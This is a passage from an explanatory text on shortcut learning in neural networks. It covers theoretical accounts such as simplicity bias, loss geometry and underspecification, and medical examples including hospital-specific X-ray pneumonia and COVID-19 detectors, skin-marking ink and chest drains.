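Yellow fingers are one of 15 inputs to a model described by Ganie, Pramanik and Zhao (2026), in *Lung cancer risk prediction using interpretable ensemble models*, which appeared in the journal PLOS ONE in September 2026. The others include age, smoking, alcohol and symptoms such as coughing. The data set has only 309 records, and 270 of those people (87%) have lung cancer. On the original data, the best version of the model classified 87 of 93 test cases correctly. Answering "cancer" every time would have got 81 right. (The paper describes a test set of 25%, which would be 77 people, but its results tables have 93.)

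Ganie and colleagues used LIME to see what the models relied on. LIME approximates a complicated model around a single case with a simpler one and reports the weight of each input. They applied it to a model that combines five others by voting. This model gave one patient an 86% probability of cancer. In that prediction, yellow fingers had a weight of +0.13 and smoking +0.08, while alcohol had the largest weight, +0.35. These weights describe only this prediction and do not estimate what causes cancer. For example, coughing counted against cancer, which may only mean that this patient did not cough.

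Ganie and colleagues attribute the low weight of smoking to correlated inputs. If smokers also tend to have yellow fingers, cough and drink, a model can get much of the same information from any of these inputs, and an explanation method will divide the weight among them. This does happen in general, and as evidence that it happened here, they report variance inflation factors of 11 for smoking and 19 for yellow fingers. An input's variance inflation factor is 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of its variation that the other inputs predict.

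These numbers are hard to take at face value. The factor for age is 43, which would mean that gender and 13 yes-or-no answers predict 98% of the variation in people's ages. Factors this large can appear when the calculation leaves out the regression's constant term, which makes any variable with a mean far from zero look predictable. The answers use 1 for no and 2 for yes. With the mean and spread the paper reports, leaving out the constant term would give smoking a factor of about 11 even if it were unrelated to every other input. The correlated-inputs explanation may still be right, but the table is weak evidence for it. Perhaps smoking does little to separate the 39 people without cancer from the rest.

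The records come from Data World, a site where people share data sets. Ganie and colleagues name the user who posted them but no hospital or country. They did not test the model in another population, so nobody knows whether its use of yellow fingers as a predictor would work elsewhere. They call the findings preliminary and advise against using the model in clinical decisions before external validation.

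### Simple and easily extracted features

In many image tasks, the intended feature is enough to determine the label. For example, a photograph of a blond person shows blond hair. Networks trained on such tasks still learn shortcuts, so bad measurement cannot explain all of them. Part of the explanation must lie in how networks learn.

Training may favour shortcuts because of *simplicity bias*, the tendency of ordinary training to find simple rules. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as that feature allows. The boundary needs one piece if the feature is high in one class and low in the other, and more if the classes alternate in bands along the feature's scale.

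In one experiment, researchers trained four standard image networks on images that each joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. Images in one class had a zero and a car, and images in the other had a one and a truck. The networks reached 100% accuracy. When the researchers shuffled the digits among the images, the predictions became no better than chance, whereas shuffling the vehicles made no difference. The networks had used only the digits, although a network trained on the vehicles alone classified them with 95.4% accuracy.

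The bias toward simple features can lower accuracy even in the original population. Shah and colleagues built data in which a simple feature could classify at most 95% of cases correctly, while each of many banded features could classify all of them. Networks of six sizes relied only on the simple feature and scored 94% to 95% on new cases. When that feature was removed, they learned the bands and reached 100%.

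This account can explain shortcuts in real data only if spurious features are simpler than the intended ones, which Shah and colleagues offer as a hypothesis. Tooth colour, for example, is plausibly simpler than the appearance of an early tumour on a scan. But researchers have had trouble defining a "feature" outside artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, give this as the reason earlier work used partly synthetic images, and they supply a rigorous definition for networks with one hidden layer. A later theoretical paper, *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), studies a task whose label depends on whether two inputs match, so neither input alone predicts the label.

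Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a model can extract it from the input. In their artificial data, a core feature indicated the right class 90% of the time and a shortcut did so no more often. They spread both features over 100 input values and made the shortcut more available by multiplying its signal. They then compared each trained network with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data. Some use of the shortcut was optimal, so only use beyond that level can be due to learning.

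When the shortcut and the core feature were equally predictive, networks relied more on the one with the stronger signal. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and its signal was 64 times as strong, networks still relied on it more than the optimal classifier did. This excess was larger in deeper networks and small in linear models. In a version with images, the shortcut was the colour of a circle and the core feature was the colour of a square. ResNet-18, a standard network, relied too much on the circle's colour when the circle was larger than the square, even if that colour was less predictive. Hermann and colleagues suggest that this may be why networks so often rely on backgrounds, which fill much of a picture, rather than on the objects in front of them. The marks that hospitals leave on X-rays may also be easy for networks to pick up, though they are small.

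A shortcut feature can be as small as one pixel. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed one pixel in each training image of a ten-class set of small photographs, using the same position and colour throughout a class. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered images classified only 15.56% of unaltered ones correctly, compared with 94.01% after training on the originals. The objects were still recognisable, since a network trained on the originals classified the altered images almost perfectly. A feature's availability therefore depends on more than its size. Wu and colleagues chose pixels that would stand out strongly from the original images, and the pixel identified the class every time.

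### When the intended feature is simple and sufficient

Simplicity cannot decide between two features that are equally simple. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, study tasks in which a simple intended feature fully determines the label and the spurious one does not. Their basic example has two features. Let shape be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and let background be +1 for grass and −1 for sand. In 90% of the training pictures, cows stand on grass and camels on sand. A linear model computes

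score = w × shape + v × background

and answers "cow" if the score is positive. Shape alone is always right, and the classifier that leaves the widest gap between the two classes sets v to zero. It is not obvious why training should produce anything else.

Nagarajan and colleagues trace the failure to two kinds of skew in the data. *Statistical skew* comes from the unequal numbers of typical and untypical pictures. In this example, with the usual classification loss and both weights starting at zero, the background weight v grows 0.8 times as fast as the shape weight w in the first training step, because the background is right in nine pictures out of ten and wrong in one. Later, the untypical pictures produce most of the remaining loss, and v levels off near ½ ln(0.9/0.1), or 1.1, while w keeps growing, but only logarithmically. With a step size of 1, w is five times v after about 400 steps,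 but reaching ten times v takes about 100,000. Training would eventually make the background negligible, but developers stop long before that.

The model classifies all four combinations of shape and background correctly throughout training, so its remaining reliance on background causes no errors until backgrounds become more extreme. After 400 steps, it would classify a camel as a cow if the background were more than five times as "grassy" as any in training.

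*Geometric skew* comes from the variety of real cases. Pictures of cows differ, and a linear model needs larger weights to separate many varied pictures than a few. The solution with the smallest weights may therefore use the background to sort the typical pictures and use shape mostly to correct the atypical ones. Nagarajan and colleagues tested the widest-gap classifier on handwritten digits, with an added two-valued feature standing in for the background, and reversed the feature's relation to the label at test time. Accuracy was lower when the relation had been stronger in training. Stopping training too early cannot explain this result, because endless training would produce the widest-gap classifier. They also show that linear models ignore the spurious feature in such easy tasks if neither skew is present.

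Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, put the blame on the loss function. For a case with label y (+1 or −1) and score f, the *margin* is y × f, which is positive when the prediction is right and larger when the model is more confident. The usual loss is

ln(1 + e^(−margin))

This loss keeps falling as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the margins even after the model classifies every training case correctly. For a linear model, training approaches the smallest weights that give every case a margin of at least 1.

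In one example, the data has an intended feature equal to the label, a shortcut that is ten times as large but matches the label in only 90% of cases, and 298 noise features. The shortcut needs a weight of only 0.1 to give that 90% the same margin as a weight of 1 on the intended feature. It predicts the wrong label for the other cases, but the model can fit those through their noise. Weights matched to one case's noise raise that case's margin in proportion to the number of noise features, while their effect on any other case grows only with the square root of that number.

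The researchers trained this model on 1,000 cases and tested it on data where the shortcut matched the label in only 10% of cases. It classified every training case correctly but fewer than 40% of the test cases. Puli and colleagues prove that the final solution depends more on the shortcut than on the intended feature if there are few enough exceptions, enough noise features and a large enough difference in scale.

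They also tested the explanation by changing the loss. A loss that penalises large margins moves training towards equal margins for all cases, which only the intended feature can provide in the linear example. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which water birds mostly appear against water and land birds against land, four such losses raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%. These are averages over just two runs, but they suggest that the loss also matters outside the artificial example.

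### Memorising the exceptions

A model can fit exceptional cases without learning anything that helps it with similar ones. Sagawa and colleagues studied the effect of making a model *overparameterised*, or much larger than it needs to be to fit every training case. Under ordinary training, accuracy was poor on the worst group at every model size, so they gave rare groups extra weight in the loss, which removes the statistical advantage of relying on the shortcut.

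Small models then had lower worst-group error than large ones. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise blond hair, and blond men were the rarest group. The smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. Networks large enough to fit all the training data had worst-group errors above 60%, even though their average error was lower. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, and no model that fitted all the training data got below 42.4%.

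Giving blond men extra weight in training makes no difference once a network can memorise each of them. Many solutions then have zero training error, and Sagawa and colleagues argue that training tends towards those that require less memorising. A network that uses gender for the majority and memorises the few blond men may have less to memorise than one that learns to recognise hair colour in difficult photographs. Their simulation supports this. Large models did worse than small ones on the exceptions only when typical cases were a large enough majority and the spurious feature was informative enough relative to the core one. When the groups were equal in size, large models did better.

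The same behaviour probably occurred in Shah and colleagues' banded data. Their networks classified 98% to almost 100% of the training cases correctly, although the simple feature they relied on could account for only 95%. The networks must have fitted the extra cases in a way that did not carry over to new ones.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Some training data fit several rules equally well, so they cannot be used to identify the rule the developers want, as in the stars and moons example from Geirhos and colleagues. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues made *underspecification* the common name for this problem in 2020. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on test cases from the original population but behave differently after a distribution shift. When smoking is badly recorded, a model that uses teeth scores better, but in underspecification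 the scores are equal, so something other than the score determines which model training returns.

Shah and colleagues trained some networks on data with one simple feature and many banded ones, and others on the banded features alone. Both kinds reached 100% accuracy, the first by using the simple feature. No test in the original population could distinguish them, but if the simple feature were scrambled in a new population, the first kind would do no better than chance and the second would be unaffected.

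Settings that developers usually choose for convenience can change which model training produces. When Puli and colleagues used standard training on CelebA, worst-group accuracy varied by more than 20 points depending on the learning rate and on weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Worst-group test accuracy was 72.8% when they chose these settings by checking the worst group in a separate set of photographs, but 57.5% when they chose by average accuracy over the two hair-colour classes, as a developer unaware of the shortcut might.

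### Where the accounts disagree

Puli and colleagues object that simplicity bias describes early training but does not explain why a network fails to learn the better feature later. In their example both features are linear, so a preference for linear rules cannot favour the shortcut. This shows that a shortcut need not be simpler than the better feature, but simplicity may still matter in the digit-and-vehicle images, where the two features differ greatly in complexity.

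Hermann and colleagues found little bias in linear models, but Puli and colleagues found that linear models relied heavily on the shortcut. The difference is probably due to noise features. Hermann and colleagues' inputs contained only the two features, so a linear model had nothing it could use to memorise exceptions, whereas Puli and colleagues included 298 noise features. Medical records with hundreds of mostly irrelevant entries look more like the second case.

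The effect of model size is less settled. In *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023) compared several of the explanations on artificial data, varying one condition at a time. Larger networks relied less on the spurious feature when the intended rule was complex but could be perfectly accurate. They relied more on the spurious feature when the classes overlapped, so that no rule based on the intended feature could be perfect, especially if the training data contained few exceptions to the spurious correlation. The second result agrees with Sagawa and colleagues' simulation, whose core features were very noisy. If these findings carry over to medicine, a larger network might help with tumours that are visible but hard to recognise, and do harm where a scan does not contain enough information for a diagnosis.

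Sreekumar and Boddeti found that, in easy tasks, ordinary training stayed accurate until about 99% of the training data followed the spurious pattern. They contrast this result with the widest-gap classifiers of Nagarajan and colleagues. However, their own data had only two dimensions, which left little room for memorising or geometric skew.

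## Shortcuts in medical images

A chest X-ray contains traces of how it was taken and stored. Radiographers place small metal letters in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side, some scanners add text, and the image's brightness and sharpness depend on the machine that took it and the software that stored it. These traces don't cause disease, but a network can easily extract them and use them to predict a diagnosis, because hospitals with different equipment also treat different patients.

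### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 112,120 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana.

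The labels marked 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images as pneumonia, but 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana ones. Much of this gap is probably due to differences in which patients were X-rayed. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff bring to inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Labelling may also explain some of the gap, because the software that processed Mount Sinai's reports counted an image as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than in the other two data sets.

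Zech and colleagues trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They tested all three on patients who were not in the training data, and used the Indiana images only for external validation. The table gives the AUCs.

| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
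| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Both networks trained at a single hospital did worse at the other hospital. Neither network's score in Indiana differed detectably from its score at the hospital where it was trained, but the Indiana set contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so a moderate drop could easily have gone unnoticed.

Training on images from both hospitals hardly improved the network's ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones in the same hospital. It scored 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone, about the same as the single-hospital networks. It looked far better than those networks only on the pooled test images, where it scored 0.931.

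The pooled AUC compares pairs of sick and healthy patients, and it is high because a model can rank most of these pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. Almost all the pneumonia cases are from Mount Sinai and most of the healthy patients are from NIH, so in nearly three-quarters of the pairs the sick patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH. Zech and colleagues checked this with a trivial model that ignored the images and scored each patient by their hospital's average pneumonia rate, and it reached an AUC of 0.861.

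The network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images scored 0.815 in Indiana, where distinguishing NIH images from Mount Sinai images is no help. This was the highest of the three Indiana scores, so there is no sign that pooling hurt the network's performance on outside patients. But pooling did make the internal test misleading, because its AUC of 0.931 overstated how well the network would work elsewhere. With the threshold set to catch at least 95% of Indiana's pneumonia cases, the network flagged 77% of the patients without pneumonia, and only 1.3% of the patients it flagged had the disease.

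### Varying the pneumonia rate

The hospitals differ in many ways, so these comparisons could have other explanations. Zech and colleagues built five artificial data sets that were meant to differ only in how strongly the hospital predicted the disease. Each had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. In every set, 5% of the 20,000 patients had pneumonia, with equal rates in men and women, but the rate at each hospital varied from set to set.

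The second column of the table below shows the AUC that a model would have if it used only the hospital to make predictions, calculated from the rates at each hospital. For example, with rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, 99% of the cases but only 47% of the non-cases come from Mount Sinai, so the AUC is 0.5 + (0.99 − 0.47)/2 = 0.76.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC from the hospital alone | Network, pooled test set | Network, Indiana |
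|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored about the same on the pooled test set and in Indiana. As the difference between the rates grew, its score rose on the pooled test set and fell in Indiana. The gap between the two scores was statistically significant in all four data sets with unequal rates.

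The decline within the Indiana column is less certain, because the confidence intervals around 0.641 (0.552 to 0.730) and 0.732 (0.645 to 0.819) overlap. Less variety among the pneumonia cases could also have caused a decline, since only ten of the thousand cases in the most unequal data sets come from one of the hospitals. But less variety would not explain why the pooled scores rose. The obvious explanation for the rise is that the network used the hospital an image came from to predict pneumonia.

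### How a network recognises a hospital

Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the hospital system from the X-ray. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images, 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images and 737 of 771 Indiana images. Heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that contribute most to a prediction, highlighted the metal letters in the corners. But the network didn't need the letters. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital system with at least 95% certainty. The identifying signal may come from how the hospital takes, processes or compresses its images, so covering the corners would not remove it.

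Training and using a model at a single hospital does not avoid the problem either. Another network classified portable X-rays from Mount Sinai as coming from the inpatient wards or the emergency department, and got all 6,254 test images right. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers learned only afterwards that the two departments had scanners from different manufacturers, and that the system stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed.

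The heat maps explain the predictions of the network that identified hospitals, so they do not show that the pneumonia networks used the same letters and textures. The experiment with the five data sets shows that the pneumonia networks did use information about the hospital, but not which features of the images revealed it.

One possible shortcut is the direction of the X-ray beam. In a standard chest X-ray, the patient stands and the beam passes from back to front. Staff usually X-ray patients who are too ill to stand from front to back, so that view is associated with severe illness. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a pneumonia network trained so that its predictions would not depend on the view. It did better than an ordinary network on images from an outside hospital, which suggests that the ordinary network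 had relied on the view and performed worse there as a result.

### COVID-19: one source for the sick, another for the healthy

In 2020, many research groups needed X-rays of COVID-19 patients quickly and took them from wherever they could. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020; journal version 2021) reconstructed the usual approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their first data set combined 408 images of COVID-19 patients, collected from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, with the same 112,120 NIH images that Zech and colleagues had used. The NIH images date from 1992 to 2015, so none of those patients could have had COVID-19. Because every positive image came from one source and every negative image from another, anything that distinguishes the sources, such as an arrow added to a journal figure, also distinguishes the diagnoses.

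The second data set was meant to be better. Its 96,270 negative images and 1,596 mostly positive images came from the same region of Spain, and one team published both collections. But the negative images came from a single hospital and the others from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each data set and tested them on both. The networks had AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on new images from their own sources, but only 0.76 and 0.70 on the other data set. They lost roughly half of their advantage over chance (an AUC of 0.5), even when trained on the more carefully constructed data set.

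A drop like this doesn't prove that a network took a shortcut, because the two data sets might have defined the disease differently, which would be a concept shift. Patients whose X-rays appear in journals probably have visible lung damage, whereas many people with a positive laboratory test do not. DeGrave and colleagues therefore relabelled the Spanish images so that a patient counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap remained, and it also remained when they replaced the network with simpler models.

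In a University of Chicago study, *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024), a COVID-19 network had an AUC of 0.76 on patients from the first year of the pandemic, but only 0.67 on a second set from the same institution that extended to January 2022. The patients, the virus or the reasons for ordering an X-ray may have changed in the meantime, so we can't tell from the lower score alone whether a shortcut was involved.

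For direct evidence, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers that show left and right between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it. For the patient without COVID-19, the network's output in log odds rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from a probability of about one in a million to about 50%. For the patient with COVID-19, it fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a probability of almost 99%. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size rarely had effects this large. The marker thus strongly affected the output, but the network also used other information in the images.

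Shoulder position had a similar effect. In the COVID-19 images, the shoulders tended to be at the upper edge. When the researchers moved a healthy patient's shoulders up to the corners of the image, the estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about 1 in 76,000 to 1 in 119. Each of these examples involves only a few images, so they show that the networks responded to markers and posture, but not how much these contributed to the overall AUC.

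The networks may also have learned something about lungs. DeGrave and colleagues trained a second kind of network to make healthy X-rays look like COVID-19 X-rays and vice versa. It changed the markers and the edges of the images, but it also made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect. The diagnostic networks usually classified the altered images as the new class. Because the images were altered in all these ways at once, this result doesn't show how much the changes to the lungs affected the classification.

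Even the performance that remained at the other hospitals may not have come from signs of disease. Networks could recognise the beam's direction and the patient's sex in both data sets. If one sex had COVID-19 more often everywhere, a network could use sex as a shortcut and still pass external validation. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much came from shortcuts that work in both data sets.

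Janizek told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that network design had a limited impact, whereas collecting better data had a sizeable one. The researchers advise that each hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative images. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a later study of four collections of COVID-19 X-rays, supports this emphasis on data, at least for some shortcuts. Sharpness and contrast alone could separate positive from negative images in COVIDx, an early open collection by computer scientists, but not in the three collections curated by medical professionals.

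One of those three, BIMCV, is related to the Spanish images on which DeGrave's networks failed. The results don't conflict, because DeGrave and colleagues took their negative images from a different collection, and a data set without differences in sharpness or contrast can still have differences in markers or posture.

### Ink on the skin

Dermatologists sometimes mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before they remove it. If they mark melanomas more often than harmless moles, ink will predict melanoma in their photographs. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested whether such markings affected a neural network trained on more than 120,000 images and already approved as a medical device in Europe.

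The researchers photographed each of 130 lesions (23 melanomas and 107 harmless moles) with and without ink. They then cropped the ink out of the marked pictures.

| Images | Melanomas detected (of 23) | False alarms (of 107 harmless moles) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

Ink more than tripled the false alarms. The moles were the same in each set, so differences between patients cannot explain the increase. In the notation used earlier, the experiment estimates the effect of do(ink) on the network's output.

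The AUC fell much less than the false alarms rose, because ink raised the scores of melanomas as well as harmless moles. The network still ranked most pairs correctly, but more than half the harmless moles scored above the alarm threshold.

The cropped pictures produced even fewer false alarms than the pictures that never had ink. Something else near the edges may have caused false alarms, or the network may have worked better with the lesion filling the frame. The researchers suggest that ink was common on the melanomas in the training images, which would explain the shortcut, but they did not report counting how many had it.

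### Chest drains and hip fractures

Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that removes the air around the lung. The drain is easy to see on an X-ray, but the collapse may be subtle. Zech and colleagues warned that many NIH images labeled "collapsed lung" also show a drain, so a network might learn to detect drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested this in 2020 and found that a network did much worse on collapsed lungs without a drain than on those with one.

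A model can score well at detecting collapsed lungs by looking only for the chest drains used to treat them. Suppose 80 of 100 patients with a collapsed lung have a drain, and 20 of 900 other patients still have one after their lungs have recovered. The model would have an AUC of 0.89. Among patients without a drain, its AUC would be 0.5, no better than chance. These patients include everyone whose collapse nobody has noticed yet, so the model would be useless in an emergency department, where a warning would help most.

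This shortcut may work everywhere, unlike a hospital's metal letters. Doctors in most hospitals treat collapsed lungs with drains, so external validation on ordinary hospital records could confirm the high AUC. The association fails earlier, before patients are diagnosed and treated. To detect this failure, researchers would need to include enough untreated patients in an external test set and report their results separately.

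Hospital routine may explain most of one network's performance at detecting hip fractures. In "Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables" (2019), Badgeley and colleagues trained the network on hip X-rays and compared what it could predict about the fracture, the patient and how the hospital had handled the scan, including which scanner it used. Its performance fell to about chance when they tested it on patients with and without fractures who were similar in the patient and hospital variables.

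This kind of matching is informative because it removes the shortcut without editing any images. It shows that this network had learned little about fractures that would help a doctor compare two similar patients imaged on the same machine, not that fractures are impossible to detect.

### Beer, beans and knees

A shortcut is easiest to recognise when the image cannot contain a medical signal for what is being predicted. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. According to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, the researchers used more than 25,000 images from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of knees, and stress that neither habit leaves a hidden trace in the joint.

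The networks must have had some other source of information, possibly the clinic where each X-ray was taken. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, identify the clinic as a potential shortcut for predicting patients' outcomes from X-rays. If people at one clinic eat refried beans more often than people at another, the clinic's equipment and markers can predict who eats them. The networks may also have used differences between patients' bodies. For example, men's knees are on average larger than women's, so if men drink more beer, knee size would predict beer drinking to some extent. Knee size would still be a spurious predictor, but standardising the scanners would not remove it.

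Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports that attempts to remove such influences were only marginally successful. Hill says that when researchers prevent a network from learning one of these elements, "it will instead learn another it previously ignored". The networks could even predict the year an X-ray was taken.

Shah and colleagues saw something similar in their artificial data, where networks learned the banded features once the simple one was gone. A network might likewise learn a real medical signal, if one exists, once the shortcut is removed. The knee study is a worst case in this respect because the images contained no legitimate signal about eating beans.

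The study also suggests that a shortcut could be mistaken for a discovery. An AUC of 0.73 on new patients from the same clinics would look like respectable evidence of a link between an image and, say, a gene or a future illness. A researcher with a plausible theory about the link might not look for another explanation.

### Race, sex and other patient characteristics

Patients' characteristics can also act as shortcuts. In 2022, Gichoya and colleagues reported that networks can identify a patient's self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, which radiologists cannot do by eye. The networks could still do this when the researchers degraded the images, and obvious candidates such as body size did not explain it. It is still unclear which features the networks use, so it is hard to block the shortcut by removing them from the images.

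It is easier to explain how models detect other characteristics. Sybil is a network that estimates a person's risk of lung cancer over the next six years from a CT scan. *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (Gaur, Vitale and colleagues, 2025) notes that Sybil's developers could use it to accurately classify a person's sex, height, weight and smoking status. A chest scan shows the chest's size and shape, and presumably some of the damage from smoke.

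That information about an attribute is present in a network doesn't mean that the network's diagnosis depends on it. Suppose a network summarises each scan in two numbers, one for the cloudiness of the lungs and one for sex, and computes

score = 2 × cloudiness + 0 × sex

Anyone can recover the patient's sex perfectly from the two numbers, but changing the second number would not change the score. Real networks have hundreds of such numbers, each of which may mix several properties, but they too can encode an attribute without using it. To show that a network uses an attribute, researchers have to change the attribute, or its link to the disease, and see whether the predictions change, as in the experiments with ink, markers and pneumonia rates.

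Using an attribute is not always a mistake. Gaur and colleagues also examined PanCan2b, a conventional formula for estimating whether a lung nodule is cancerous, which explicitly includes the patient's sex. Smoking causes lung cancer, so if Sybil detects smoking damage in a scan and raises its risk estimate, it may be using a rather good substitute for a smoking history, though one that adds less among heavy smokers than in the general population.

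Gaur and colleagues compared the models' performance in different groups on 5,911 scans from an American screening trial. Sybil's AUC was 0.88 for women and 0.81 for men. The second network, Venkadesh21, estimates the risk that a nodule is cancerous. At a threshold where it flagged 10% of scans without cancer, it detected 69% of the cancers in White participants but only 39% in Black participants. The estimate for Black participants is based on only 28 scans with cancer, but its confidence interval (23% to 59%) is entirely below the one for White participants (65% to 73%).

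Clinical risk factors in the trial's records did not explain these gaps, and the researchers say the gaps may be unfair. An unexplained gap does not show that a network used a shortcut, because a network can do worse in a group without using group membership if it has seen few examples from that group or if the tumours are harder to see. Too few examples could partly explain the gap for Venkadesh21, since Black participants contributed only 3.2% of the scans in the comparison. This does not explain Sybil's gap well, because Sybil did better for women, who were the minority.

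In 2024, Yang and colleagues studied more directly how encoding demographic attributes relates to unfairness, mainly with chest X-rays. Networks that encoded these attributes more strongly tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. Corrections could reduce the gaps at the hospital that supplied the training data, but the improvement often did not carry over to other hospitals. Networks that encoded less demographic information tended to be fairer at those other hospitals. This pattern across networks is evidence of a link, but it doesn't prove that encoding caused the gap in any one of them.

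A correction that balances a network's errors between groups can fail at another hospital simply because the mix of patients and machines is different there. For example, after such a correction, a network might miss 10% of the sick patients in group A. In group B, it might miss 6% of the sick patients scanned on a fixed machine and 26% of those scanned on a portable one. If a fifth of group B's sick patients have portable scans, the network also misses 10% of that group overall, so it looks fair. At another hospital, where three-fifths of them have portable scans, it misses 18%.

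### Large pretrained models

Many developers now start with a *foundation model*, a large model pretrained on many images, instead of training a network from scratch for each disease. The foundation model turns each image into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. A hospital can then train a small classifier on the embeddings with relatively few labelled cases. Foundation models exist for both radiology and pathology. Pathology laboratories differ in how they stain tissue and scan slides, much as hospitals differ in their X-ray equipment.

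*SHORTKIT-ML*, a paper about software for finding shortcuts in embeddings, warns that if an embedding contains a shortcut, every classifier built on it can use that shortcut. When an ordinary network learns to recognise hospitals, the problem affects one task, but a widely used foundation model could pass the same shortcut on to dozens of tasks.

Whether the signature changes any diagnoses also depends on the second stage of training. In the experiment by Zech and colleagues, the network could recognise the hospital whatever the pneumonia rates were, but this did no detectable harm when the hospitals had equal rates. By the same reasoning, an embedding that reveals the hospital should do little harm if each hospital has about the same share of sick patients in the final classifier's training data. If most of the cancers come from one laboratory and most of the healthy tissue from another,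 ordinary training will reward the classifier for recognising the laboratory, however many images the foundation model was trained on.

A model that learns to represent images in great detail will also tend to represent the details that identify a scanner. This is a reason to expect larger models to inherit the problem, but it doesn't show how often they do. More varied pretraining may well make medical features easier to extract, which would reduce a model's reliance on the shortcut.

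Some medical networks have worked well in new populations. According to Gaur and colleagues, Sybil did well on other patients from the American trial it was trained on and on screening data from two hospitals, one in the USA and one in Taiwan. Venkadesh21, trained on the same American trial, performed about as well as chest radiologists on nodules from a Danish trial. Both networks use CT scans from organised screening, where participants are scanned for the same reason and under a fixed protocol, so there may be fewer differences in hospital routine to exploit. Training on data from a trial with 33 centres probably helped too.

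Sybil can identify sex, weight and smoking status, yet it succeeded in Taiwan and the USA, so encoding such traits isn't enough reason to reject a model. But the gap between men and women in the American data is a reason to check Sybil's results separately for each group at a new hospital.

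## Shortcuts in health records and risk scores

Health records contain traces of what doctors suspected and did, which a model can use as shortcuts, much as it can use the metal letters on an X-ray. As Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) point out in *Biases in electronic health record data*, even the date beside a diabetes code is the day a doctor made the diagnosis, not the day the disease began.

Sicker patients also have more data in their records. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 people who had received anaesthetics. Severely ill patients had laboratory results on five times as many days as healthy ones, so researchers who keep only patients with plenty of results will mostly keep the sick. The recorded outcome may also depend on the care patients receive. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* gives the example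 of two fluids for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Patients who get albumin, the more expensive fluid, are more likely to have a billing code for sepsis, while those who get the cheaper one have the code only if they are very ill.

### Asthma and pneumonia

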